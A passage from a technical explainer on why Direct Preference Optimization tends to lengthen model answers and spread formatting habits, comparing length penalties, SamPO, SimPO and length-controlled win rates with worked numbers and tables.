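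They also fine-tuned a small recurrent network on one sequence of choices, then trained it on a single preference for that sequence over another. DPO lowered the probability of both sequences and moved a substantial share of that probability to sequences outside the pair. Two related methods did the same, so the problem isn't specific to DPO's logistic loss.

The probability might go to longer answers, but it might equally go to rude or ungrammatical ones. When the preference labels slightly favour length and no pair shows that a 300-token reply is too long, however, training pushes the model somewhat towards longer answers, and little in the data counteracts this.

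If so, a model that relies on simple features should be affected most. Rafailov and colleagues repeated the length regression on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using TL;DR and each model's own answers to new prompts. Length explained much more of the variance in the smallest model than in the other two. It also explained more when a model stayed close to its reference model.

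That second result can be consistent with the finding that smaller betas produce longer answers, because the regression measures the share of the change that goes with length, not how long the answers are. A model that has changed a lot may write longer answers than one that has changed only a little, yet length may account for less of its change because it also differs in other ways. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity or little room to change relies on the simplest features available. Because the regression uses the models' own answers, some correlation is expected at every model size, but this doesn't readily explain why the smallest model stands out.

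### Counting tokens in the margin

Lu and colleagues accept that biased data contribute to verbosity but place part of the cause in the loss itself. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is one as well:

implicit reward of y = β · Σ log( π(token) / π_ref(token) )

Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. A longer answer adds more terms to the sum that gives the implicit reward, so its reward can be larger even when none of its tokens' probabilities has changed more than those in the shorter answer.

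For example, suppose the chosen answer has 80 tokens and the rejected one has 40, and training has raised the natural log-probability of every token in both by 0.05, making each token about 5% more likely than under the reference model. At a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 80 × 0.05 = 0.4 for the chosen answer and 0.1 × 40 × 0.05 = 0.2 for the rejected one. The margin of 0.2 comes entirely from the difference in length.

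Lu and colleagues argue that DPO therefore overestimates the reward in pairs with longer chosen answers and underestimates it in pairs with shorter ones. Pairs with overestimated rewards then contribute more to the gradient, and the model learns to write longer answers.

The first half of this argument holds only while training raises token probabilities. If training has lowered the log-probability of every token by 0.05, the longer answer's total log-probability falls further, and the margin becomes −0.2. The second half conflicts with the gradient weight, σ(−m), which shrinks as the margin grows. The table shows both effects for the same two answers.

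| Change in each token's log-probability | Margin and weight if the 80-token answer is chosen | Margin and weight if the 40-token answer is chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +0.05 | +0.2, weight 0.45 | −0.2, weight 0.55 |
| −0.05 | −0.2, weight 0.55 | +0.2, weight 0.45 |

When probabilities rise, an overestimated pair has less weight, whereas the argument depends on it having more. But when probabilities fall, the pair with the longer chosen answer has more weight, so the two errors cancel and the conclusion may still hold.

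Falling probabilities are probably normal. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before DPO, so those answers resemble what the reference model would write. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, a model that moves away from its reference model will on average make such answers less likely. The rejected answer's probability usually falls further, which raises both margins in the lower row, but the pair with the longer chosen answer still has the smaller margin. Summing over tokens could therefore favour length by making it look as if the model has not learned these pairs well enough.

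The sum also affects the direction of the update. A long answer contributes more terms to the gradient, which raise the probability of its tokens if it is chosen and lower it if it is rejected. If the longer answer were chosen in half the pairs and rejected in the other half, these effects would roughly cancel. The loss therefore makes length matter, but whether training favors longer or shorter answers depends largely on the data.

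*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives another reason the loss might favour long answers. Longer texts usually have lower probabilities, and the derivative of the loss with respect to an answer's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. On this account, DPO strongly raises the probability of a long answer when it is the chosen one. When the long answer is the rejected one, DPO mainly lowers its probability and does little to raise that of the short answer.

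A weakness of this argument is that a long answer's low probability doesn't give it extra influence. Training adjusts the model's parameters, not the probabilities themselves, and the DPO gradient gives the log-probabilities of the two answers equal coefficients with opposite signs. The paper is right, however, that lowering the probability of a long answer doesn't guarantee a short one, since the lost probability can go to other long answers.

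Changing the sum is a more direct test. Lu and colleagues devised SamPO, a version of DPO that computes the margin from equal numbers of randomly selected tokens in the two answers. If the token sum were the main cause of verbosity, SamPO should reliably produce shorter answers than DPO. It did in three of their four comparisons, but its summaries on TL;DR were longer. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained two models on another dataset, and both wrote longer answers with SamPO than with DPO. The token sum probably matters in some settings, but it can't be the whole explanation.

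### Training on pairs sorted by length

Lu and colleagues also extracted two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer than the rejected one and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning, on each subset and on the full dataset. They tested the resulting models on five benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

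| Training | GSM8K | IFEval | Average of five benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before DPO | 40.6 | 37.2 | 49.7 |
| DPO, all pairs | 42.6 | 43.8 | 52.0 |
| DPO, chosen answer longer | 41.2 | 37.9 | 51.0 |
| DPO, chosen answer shorter | 34.5 | 6.0 | 40.6 |
| SamPO, chosen answer shorter | 41.7 | 33.9 | 49.7 |

Training on the longer-chosen subset did not lower these scores, but training on the shorter-chosen subset badly damaged the model, and its IFEval score fell from 37.2 to 6.0. The researchers attribute the damage to DPO underestimating the reward in these pairs and so failing to learn from the quality of the answers.

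A simpler explanation is that every pair in the subset favours the shorter answer, so the model can match the preference labels just by writing less. Very short answers would do badly on tasks that require worked solutions or detailed instructions. The explanation fits the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where scores fell by less than one point. A model that learns to write more can still include the correct solution, so its scores fall less on tasks that require one.

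SamPO repaired most of the damage with the same pairs, so summing over tokens clearly helps length affect the loss. But benchmark scores don't measure length directly, and the collapse on the pairs where the chosen answer was shorter suggests that DPO can train a model to favour short answers as readily as long ones. The collapse is therefore poor evidence that the loss itself favours longer answers.

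The starting model also matters. Lu and colleagues trained Tulu2-13B and Llama3-8B-Instruct on the full UltraFeedback dataset and measured their answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu2-13B | 262 tokens | 372 tokens |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 421 tokens | 422 tokens |

Tulu2-13B's answers became 42% longer. The public DPO version, trained by the model's own developers, averaged 382 tokens, so the increase doesn't seem to depend on one team's settings. Llama's average answer length didn't change.

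Lu and colleagues attribute Llama's stable answer length to its earlier training. Meta had already put the model through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, whereas Tulu2-13B had been through only supervised fine-tuning. Llama may therefore have learned much of the preference for length before this experiment, when its answers were already longer than Tulu's were after DPO. But Llama's raw win rate also rose by less than one point, while Tulu's more than doubled. Perhaps this round of DPO had little effect on Llama overall, in which case its stable length is weak evidence that it resists verbosity.

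Tulu's increase is more surprising because *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the length differences between UltraFeedback's chosen and rejected answers as almost evenly distributed around zero. However, a skew that matters could easily be missed in a histogram. By the rough rule above, an average difference of 11 tokens is enough for an increase of 110 tokens at a beta of 0.1, and UltraFeedback's answers often run to hundreds of tokens. Developers should check a dataset's balance by calculating the average length difference and dividing it by beta, rather than relying on a plot.

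### Models that mark their own answers

DPO can also create a length skew that was not in the original data. This can happen when developers train in several rounds and let the model label the preference pairs for the next round. Chen and colleagues studied a method of this kind, starting with two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers from the current model and ranked them by that model's implicit reward. They used the highest-ranked answer as the chosen one and the lowest-ranked as the rejected one.

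In the first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. No person had expressed a preference for any of these answers.

The correlation between length and implicit reward is much more harmful when the implicit reward labels new preference pairs than in Park and colleagues' regression. The regression described a model that training had already changed, and much of the correlation could have come from summing log-ratios over more tokens. With new pairs labeled this way, the next round trains the model to write longer answers, whatever caused the correlation.

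Taking the best and worst of 16 answers also widens the gap. If the implicit rewards roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of 16 lie about 3.5 standard deviations apart, against 1.1 for two random answers. Any length difference that comes with the reward difference grows in proportion, so it is about three times what it would be if the model had written only two answers per prompt.

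To see how much the skew contributed, the researchers built another version of the dataset, subtracting a length penalty from each answer's score before ranking the answers. They set the penalty so that chosen and rejected answers had nearly equal average lengths. They then trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on each version, with and without original UltraFeedback pairs mixed in.

| Training data | Average output with the skew | Average output without it |
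| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-marked pairs only | 2,570 characters | 2,109 characters |
| Half self-marked, half UltraFeedback | 2,600 characters | 1,848 characters |

The skew made the outputs 22% longer in the first case and 41% longer in the second. Adding UltraFeedback pairs did not shorten the answers while the self-marked half remained skewed.

The implicit reward was somewhat useful for judging answers. On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data. But GPT-4o may also favour longer answers, which could explain some of this agreement.

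Repeated training has a less consistent effect on length when the model doesn't mark its own pairs. Lu and colleagues tested a form of iterative DPO that keeps the original marks but updates the reference model between rounds, so the model can move further from where it began. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised the average length of Tulu2-13B's answers from 372 to 400 tokens but lowered Llama's from 422 to 403. Pythia's answers on HH-RLHF stayed at about 250 tokens, while its summaries on TL;DR grew from 54 to 67. More rounds don't always bring longer answers, but the risk is greater when each round's marks come from the model's own implicit reward.

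### Whether newer models still lengthen

DPO still lengthened answers in experiments published in 2026, though by less than the doubling seen with Pythia. The clearest measurements come from Ferrara and colleagues, who used the human-labelled MultiPref dataset. They trained each model three times with different random seeds and measured the length of its answers to 300 new prompts.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Increase |
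| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 289 tokens | 385 tokens | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 310 tokens | 378 tokens | 22% |

The increase was smaller in the larger model, as Rafailov and colleagues' results would suggest. But the two models come from different families, and the researchers updated all the parameters of the small one but trained the large one with LoRA, which trains only a small set of new parameters. Size, model family or training method could explain the difference. There is little direct evidence on models much larger than Tulu2-13B.

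In MultiPref, an answer with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in its pair was preferred about 73% of the time. That is a far stronger preference than in HH-RLHF, yet the answers grew by no more than a third. The rough rule gives a much larger increase at a beta of 0.1, so these runs must have stopped well short of the ideal solution. The rule is more useful for explaining why a small skew can matter than for predicting how much longer a particular model's answers will become.

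Some of the extra length may also have been worthwhile, since a longer answer is sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues therefore checked how often the implicit reward agreed with new human judgements. After DPO, the reward was more accurate on pairs with a large difference in length than on other pairs, by 12.6 percentage points for Qwen and 9.5 for Llama. Both models had evidently learned to use length to predict what annotators would choose. Annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, but the models hardly used it more often after training.

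Preference labels can change the length of a model's outputs even when the answers in the dataset stay the same. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two ways of labelling the same set of answers, either asking GPT-4o which is better or always choosing the answer from the larger model. Training on GPT-4o's labels produced outputs about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval 2 than training on the labels based on model size. The paper identifies the known preference of judge models for longer answers as the likely cause.

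Choosing answers by model size may not remove the length skew, because the two models may write answers of different lengths. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that chosen and rejected answers in pairs from Qwen and Gemma models were easy to tell apart by length alone. DPO can then lower its loss by learning which lengths are typical of the chosen model, without learning what makes that model's answers better.

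DPO can also shorten answers. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), it reduced the average answer on Arena-Hard from 1,254 to 921 tokens for a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and from 580 to 533 for an instruction-tuned model. Win rates rose from 10% to 39% and from 38% to 54%, respectively. The first model's answers were very long and rarely won, so DPO could remove a lot of text without making them worse. Whether DPO lengthens a model's answers probably depends on their initial length, as well as on how strongly the preference pairs favor longer answers.

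At the other extreme, a model may fail to stop at all. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports this in a variant of DPO that teaches a model new facts from synthetic preference pairs. After too much training, the model often answered the question and then repeated an explanatory sentence until it reached the length cap. In the responses that hit the cap, the answer typically appeared 6% of the way through the text. One response ran to 1,741 words and repeated the same sentence 23 times. The paper identifies this as the extrapolation that Park and colleagues described. That is plausible, but a general failure to produce the end marker would look the same.

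## Limiting answer length during training

Developers can limit verbosity by changing either the DPO loss or the preference pairs. The usual win rate favors long answers, so they need a measure without that bias to tell whether a change has worked.

### Win rates adjusted for length

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) used a single sentence in the prompt to ask the baseline model for either concise answers or as much detail as possible. Against its own ordinary answers, the model won 22.9% of comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail.

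To remove this effect, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + ψγ_x )

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice, and the last term adjusts for how difficult instruction x is for the baseline. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the probabilities obtained by setting ΔL to zero for every instruction.

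Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, φ is 1, and the model's answers are all one standard deviation longer. If we ignore the instruction term, the model's raw win rate is σ(tanh 1), or 68%, and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

With this adjustment, the baseline scored 41.9% for concise answers and 51.6% for detailed ones, a much smaller gap than before. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A DPO-trained Mistral model whose answers averaged 2,616 characters fell eight places on the leaderboard, while a version of GPT-4 that averaged 1,140 characters rose 20.

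The regression can't separate padding from useful length. If longer answers win because they include a step that the baseline left out, the regression attributes part of that win to length and removes it from the score. The adjustment also leaves other biases in place, such as a judge's preference for lists or for its own writing.

Very short answers can inflate the adjusted win rate too. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

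### A charge for every token

Park and colleagues go back to the reward that training is meant to maximise and subtract a fixed charge α for each token. An answer with |y| tokens then earns r(x, y) − α|y|, and the best model becomes:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( (r(x, y) − α|y|) / β ) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + α|y| + β log Z(x)

The term with Z(x) cancels between the two answers, as it does in ordinary DPO. The loss for a pair is therefore:

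−log σ( m + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

When the chosen answer is longer, a length penalty adds to the margin, so the model can reach a low loss without raising the longer answer's probability as much.

With an α of 0.01, a chosen answer of 80 tokens and a rejected one of 40, the new term is 0.4. At the start of training, when the margin is 0, this lowers the pair's gradient weight from 0.50 to 0.40. Swapping the lengths makes the term −0.4 and raises the weight to 0.60.

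Park and colleagues describe this as a separate learning rate for each pair, but the penalty also changes the optimal margin. If 60% of annotators prefer the 80-token answer, that margin is 0.41 under plain DPO. With the penalty it is almost exactly zero, so the model should learn no preference between the two answers.

In the experiments with Pythia 2.8B, the penalised models wrote only slightly longer answers than the fine-tuned model. At the same beta, the penalty raised the win rate slightly on HH-RLHF and lowered it slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. This is a good result for the penalty because GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour longer answers.

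The larger gains come from comparing models with answers of about equal length. A beta of 0.5 also keeps answers short. Models with a smaller beta and the length penalty wrote answers of about the same length, but their win rates were close to 20% better on HH-RLHF and 15% better on TL;DR. They had also moved significantly further from the reference model. The penalty is therefore a better way to limit length than a large beta, but these figures are not gains over ordinary DPO at its usual length.

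Plain DPO's win rate on HH-RLHF peaked early, whereas the run with the length penalty kept improving for two epochs. The penalised run finished with a higher win rate, its answers were little more than half as long, and it diverged less than 40% as much from the reference model.

Choosing α is harder than it looks from the formula. For TL;DR, the paper gives 0.05 in the experiment on answer length, 0.2 and 0.5 in the one on win rates, and 0.02 and 0.05 in the appendix, so it's unclear which value produced the 15% gain. The last section's calculation from the length skew is also too rough to set α. By that calculation, an α of 0.01 is about 14 times the length preference in HH-RLHF, which should have made the answers much shorter than the fine-tuned model's, but they were still slightly longer. Developers therefore have to try several values and measure the answers.

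### Equal token counts and averages

The penalty leaves DPO's sum over tokens as it is, whereas SamPO, the method from Lu and colleagues, changes it. For each pair, SamPO takes the length of the shorter answer, T = min(|y⁺|, |y⁻|), and randomly draws T token positions from each answer. The margin uses only those positions:

m = β Σ_{t in S⁺} log( π(t) / π_ref(t) ) − β Σ_{t in S⁻} log( π(t) / π_ref(t) )

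S⁺ and S⁻ are the two sets of sampled tokens. The model still processes both answers in full, so each token's probability depends on all the text before it. With answers of 80 and 40 tokens, SamPO uses all 40 tokens of the shorter answer and a random half of the longer one. In the last section's example, the difference in length alone gave DPO a margin of 0.2 between two such answers, which SamPO reduces to zero.

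Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, average over tokens instead of sampling them, and also remove the reference model. The reward is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by beta, and the loss is:

−log σ( (β / |y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β / |y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

A pair's gradient weight falls below one half only when the chosen answer leads by more than the target γ. Suppose an 80-token chosen answer has a log-probability of −80 and a 40-token rejected answer has one of −48. The averages per token are −1.0 and −1.2, so the chosen answer leads even though its total is lower. With a beta of 2, the lead is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If γ is 1, the lead is smaller than the target and the pair has a weight of 0.65.

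Without averaging log-probability over an answer's length, SimPO produced long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate with a Mistral model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. DPO may not need the same change, because comparing each answer with the reference model already offsets some of the effect of length. The correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with it.

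Removing the reference model cuts running time by about 20%, but then nothing in the loss keeps the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep it there.

The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) keeps DPO's reference model but averages the log-ratio over tokens, with a beta of 5. The usual beta is about 0.1, but averaging divides by the answer's length, which leaves 0.05 per token for a 100-token answer. The report describes the averaging as removing length bias, but it removes only the part that comes from summing over tokens. If annotators consistently choose longer answers, the averaged loss can still teach the model to write them.

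A compromise is to give less weight to the tokens in the longer answer that extend past the length of the shorter one. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* does this, according to *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025). With a weight of 0.3, the setting used in the 2025 paper's comparison, an 80-token answer paired with a 40-token one counts as 52 tokens.

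### The developers' own comparisons

Lu and colleagues compared SamPO with the length penalty and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, after training two models on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Tulu2-13B, length-controlled win rate | Tulu2-13B, tokens | Llama3-8B, length-controlled win rate | Llama3-8B, tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 15.0% | 372 | 23.2% | 422 |
| Length penalty | 13.4% | 250 | 27.4% | 377 |
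| SimPO | 7.8% | 336 | 31.3% | 375 |
| SamPO | 17.6% | 339 | 32.0% | 375 |

SamPO has the best score for both models, though its lead over SimPO on Llama is less than a point. When the researchers repeated an iterative version of SamPO with three random seeds, its scores varied by about a point, so that lead may be due to chance.

They also trained Pythia 2.8B and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the fine-tuned model. The resulting win rates are not adjusted for length.

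| Method | HH-RLHF, win rate | HH-RLHF, tokens | TL;DR, win rate | TL;DR, tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 74.5% | 250 | 61.0% | 54 |
| Length penalty | 69.0% | 246 | 58.1% | 47 |
| SimPO | 78.9% | 14.8 | 33.3% | 32 |
| SamPO | 82.8% | 113 | 65.7% | 70 |

The length penalty seems to have had almost no effect on HH-RLHF, which conflicts with Park and colleagues' results at the same α of 0.01. But the figure is doubtful. The researchers capped Pythia's answers at 256 tokens, so an average near 250 means that most answers reached the cap, which could have hidden a real difference between DPO and the penalty. The paper also reports exactly the same average, 246.28, for an unrelated method, which may be a copying error.

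SamPO's developers ran all the competing methods themselves, mostly with the same settings. The shared settings matter most for SimPO, because Meng and colleagues found that the best learning rate differs between methods and strongly affects results. SimPO did badly on Pythia and Tulu, where the learning rate was 10⁻⁶, and well on Llama, where it was less than half that. The higher rate may have been too high for SimPO, although Meng and colleagues used it for one of their four main models.

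Their own comparison has the opposite weakness. The length penalty may have done poorly against SimPO because it was much too strong. SimPO beat both DPO and the penalty on length-controlled win rate in all four settings, and the penalty was within about two points of DPO. They tuned every method, but the smallest α they tried for the penalty was 0.05. At that value, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer starts with a gradient weight of less than 1%, so it has almost no effect on training. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* also searched for the best α and chose 0.003.

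SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four settings, by up to 26% on AlpacaEval 2, and shorter in the other.

In the only one of these comparisons with human evaluation, 30 annotators judged whether answers from a model based on Qwen1.5-72B were acceptable. The average share judged acceptable was 72% with DPO and 78% with SamPO, with most of the gain in logical reasoning. Because the annotators judged each answer as pass or fail, a preference for length probably mattered less than it would in a choice between two answers. But without figures for answer length, it's unclear whether shorter answers caused the gain.

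### When answers become too short

SimPO's answers on HH-RLHF averaged 14.8 tokens, less than a fifth of the length of the dataset's chosen answers. In one example, the preferred reply offered to give the user some links, while SimPO's reply was just "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the fine-tuned model's 79% of the time. Lu and colleagues suspect that having to choose between two answers favoured the simpler one. A judge that usually prefers long answers can still favour very short ones, so a high win rate doesn't rule out that training has made answers too short. On TL;DR, where a summary has to contain the main points, SimPO's summaries were sometimes ungrammatical and won only a third of their comparisons.

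SamPO can also shorten answers too much. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, SamPO's answers to reading-comprehension questions shrank to two words, the label "Answer" and the answer itself. The paper suggests that sampling stops the loss from lowering the probability of long rejected answers in proportion to their length, so the model gains nothing by giving reasons. This is hard to follow, since penalizing long answers less should make them more likely. The paper calls its explanation untested, and all the methods shared one learning rate, so poor tuning is another possible cause.

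Ferrara and colleagues found a milder overcorrection with the length penalty. On MultiPref, the penalty removed 77 to 89% of the length that DPO had added, but when two answers differed greatly in length, the penalised model tended to prefer the shorter one. In their view, the penalty reversed the bias instead of removing it. In their test, SamPO produced longer answers than plain DPO, by about 36 tokens for the smaller model and 5 tokens for the larger.

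### Tests by other teams

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), which introduces a method called POET, tested several existing methods on Mistral-7B. POET keeps the same number of tokens from the start of each answer, whereas SamPO draws them from anywhere in the answer. Comparisons like this usually come from researchers promoting a new method, who have less reason to favour one older method over another.

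| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 12.9% | 10.6% | 1,569 |
| DPO with SamPO | 22.4% | 15.6% | 1,319 |
| DPO with POET | 24.7% | 17.7% | 1,401 |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 18.0% | 1,777 |
| SimPO with SamPO | 19.6% | 17.6% | 1,789 |

SamPO shortened DPO's answers by 16% and raised both win rates, which is strong support because the team that tested it has a rival method. As expected, adding SamPO to SimPO brought no improvement, because SimPO already uses an average in place of the sum that SamPO corrects. SimPO also beat DPO, but with longer answers.

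*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* compared the methods on Arena-Hard, which does not adjust for length. When training started from a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, SimPO had a higher win rate than DPO (47% against 39%) with shorter answers (an average of 796 tokens against 921). The length penalty reduced the average to 731 tokens but also lowered the win rate to 29%. When training started from an instruction-tuned model, all three methods had win rates of 54% or 55%, and their average answer lengths differed by fewer than 30 tokens.

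*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) added the penalty to several rounds of DPO, where it also had a small effect. The best setting reduced the average answer length from 1,709 to 1,613 characters, while the length-controlled win rate stayed at about 13%.

Differences in the starting model, the data and the tuning can change which method looks best, so these results don't give a stable ranking. SamPO shortened Mistral's answers but lengthened those of both models trained on MultiPref. SimPO's answers were much shorter than DPO's in some tests and longer in others. The penalty nearly always shortened answers, but the reduction ranged from a few per cent to a third.

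### Balancing the pairs by length

Developers can also change the data instead of the loss. The simplest way is to discard pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. In MultiPref, annotators preferred the much longer answer in about 73 of every 100 pairs that contained one. To balance these pairs at 27 on each side, developers would have to discard 46 of every 100.

A less restrictive method is to match only the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers across the dataset. This removes the overall length skew but lets long answers win when the prompt asks for detail and short ones win when the question is simple. The model can still extrapolate to lengths that no pair covers.

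Keeping only the pairs with shorter chosen answers is not a solution, given the damage it did to Tulu2-13B in the last section.

When a model or a reward model scores the answers in each pair, developers can adjust the scores before choosing a winner. Chen and colleagues adjusted the scores of a model that judged its own answers, and removing the skew toward long answers made its outputs considerably shorter. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* tried a similar deduction for length with much less success. The average answer shrank by only 20 characters, and the length-controlled win rate fell by about a point. The deduction may have been too small.

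*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trains the reward model so that its scores depend less on features such as length, and then uses standard DPO. It reports a higher win rate and better length control than DPO with the length penalty. The method needs a separate reward model, but many developers already use one to label their preference pairs.

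### Questions that need long answers

A worked proof needs more words than a date does, and annotators who prefer the longer proof are not making a mistake. Methods for limiting length differ in how they allow for this.

The length penalty subtracts the same amount of reward per token for every prompt. At an α of 0.01, an answer that is 200 tokens longer loses 2 more units of reward. Under Bradley–Terry, it makes up for that loss only if annotators would prefer it at least 88% of the time. A full proof might meet that threshold, but a longer answer that 80% of people prefer would not. Length-controlled win rates involve a similar assumption, because the regression applies one length effect per model to every instruction.

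SamPO and averaging are meant to stop the number of tokens from enlarging the margin without treating long answers as worse, so the model can still learn to write at length where annotators want it. This suits difficult questions that need long answers, but it can also leave the model verbose when the preference labels themselves favour length. SamPO also relies on a random sample of tokens to represent the whole answer. In a few epochs, it may seldom sample the sentence that made a long answer better.

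The penalty may hurt performance in mathematics. On GSM8K, it did worse than plain DPO in three of the four settings tested by Meng and colleagues, including a drop from 49.8 to 43.9 for an instruction-tuned Llama model. Lu and colleagues found a smaller drop for Tulu, from 43.4 to 40.7, and a slight rise for Llama. These scores don't show whether the solutions became shorter, and Meng and colleagues used large values of α. SimPO's GSM8K scores also fell well below DPO's in some of these tests, so the problem isn't specific to an explicit penalty.

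BA-DPO, Ferrara and colleagues' method, is meant to estimate how much of the preference for longer answers is bias. In MultiPref, much longer answers were preferred 73% of the time. Treating that whole preference as bias would give a correction of 0.99, the log-odds of 73%. During training, the correction settled at 0.77 to 0.81 for the smaller model and 0.69 to 0.71 for the larger, which leaves roughly a fifth to a third of the preference as a possible sign of quality. This is more plausible than assuming that all extra length is worthless, but no independent measurement shows that the split is correct.

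Even in that experiment, it is hard to tell whether the shorter answers were as good. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the reward model's scores rose with answer length, from 4.9 before DPO to 6.1 with BA-DPO, 6.5 with plain DPO and 6.7 with SamPO. BA-DPO may have scored lower than plain DPO because it removed useful content, or only because the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers.

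## How formatting, flattery and other habits pass into the model

When a feature is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, a model can lower its DPO loss by making that feature more likely, whether or not it made the answers better. Length is the best-studied example. Annotators may have liked the feature itself, or it may have accompanied something else they liked. For example, if a strong model writes more accurate answers and also uses more bulleted lists, annotators who favor accuracy will choose more answers with lists, even if they never notice the lists.

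### One feature in numbers

Suppose the reference model uses a bulleted list in 20% of its answers. The dataset contains many pairs in which only one answer has a list, and annotators choose the one with the list 55% of the time. The loss is lowest when a list adds ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20, to an answer's implicit reward. At a beta of 0.1, this multiplies the odds of writing a list by about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.86, so the trained model uses lists in 65% of its answers.

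The table gives the share of answers with a list at the lowest loss, starting from 20%.

| How often annotators choose the answer with the list | Beta 0.5 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 23% | 36% | 55% |
| 55% | 27% | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 36% | 94% | 99.9% |

This is hard to detect from the training loss. With a 55% preference for lists and a beta of 0.1, the use of lists more than triples, but the average loss on these pairs falls only from 0.693 to 0.688.

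As with length, real runs usually stop short of the ideal solution, so most increases should be smaller than these. The final rate also depends on the starting rate. If the reference model uses lists in one answer out of a thousand, multiplying the odds by 7.4 still leaves lists in fewer than one answer out of a hundred.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the formatting of chosen and rejected answers in four collections of preference pairs, including about 50,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users and 170,000 AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4. Both people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger than people's, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

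The preference for longer answers was weaker in UltraFeedback, perhaps because GPT-4 rated separate qualities instead of giving one overall rating. UltraFeedback's chosen answers still averaged 198 words and its rejected ones 175, which helps explain why Tulu2-13B wrote longer answers after training on it.

Such counts can't show whether the formatting caused the choice. To test this, the researchers removed a feature from answers that contained it and asked various judges to compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each feature. A judge indifferent to the feature would prefer the original about half the time.

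| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Zephyr, a DPO model | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% | 21.0% |

The last row uses the implicit reward of Zephyr, a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback. This reward favours exclamation marks, slightly favours links, is neutral on lists and penalises bold text. So a DPO model doesn't necessarily pick up the habits of the judge that rated its training data, at least when the ratings are as detailed as UltraFeedback's.

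Zephyr's figures are harder to interpret than the others, though. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and removing a feature also removes tokens. If training lowered the probability of most tokens in these answers, the version with the feature would score lower because it is longer, whatever the extra words were. The implicit reward also measures only what changed during DPO, so it could be neutral toward lists even if the model wrote many of them both before and after training.

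### Adding a bias on purpose

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data it takes to create a preference. They removed every pair with the relevant formatting from a version of UltraFeedback, then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had the formatting and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture and repeated the removal test.

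| Share of added pairs | Prefers bold, after adding bold pairs | Prefers lists, after adding list pairs |
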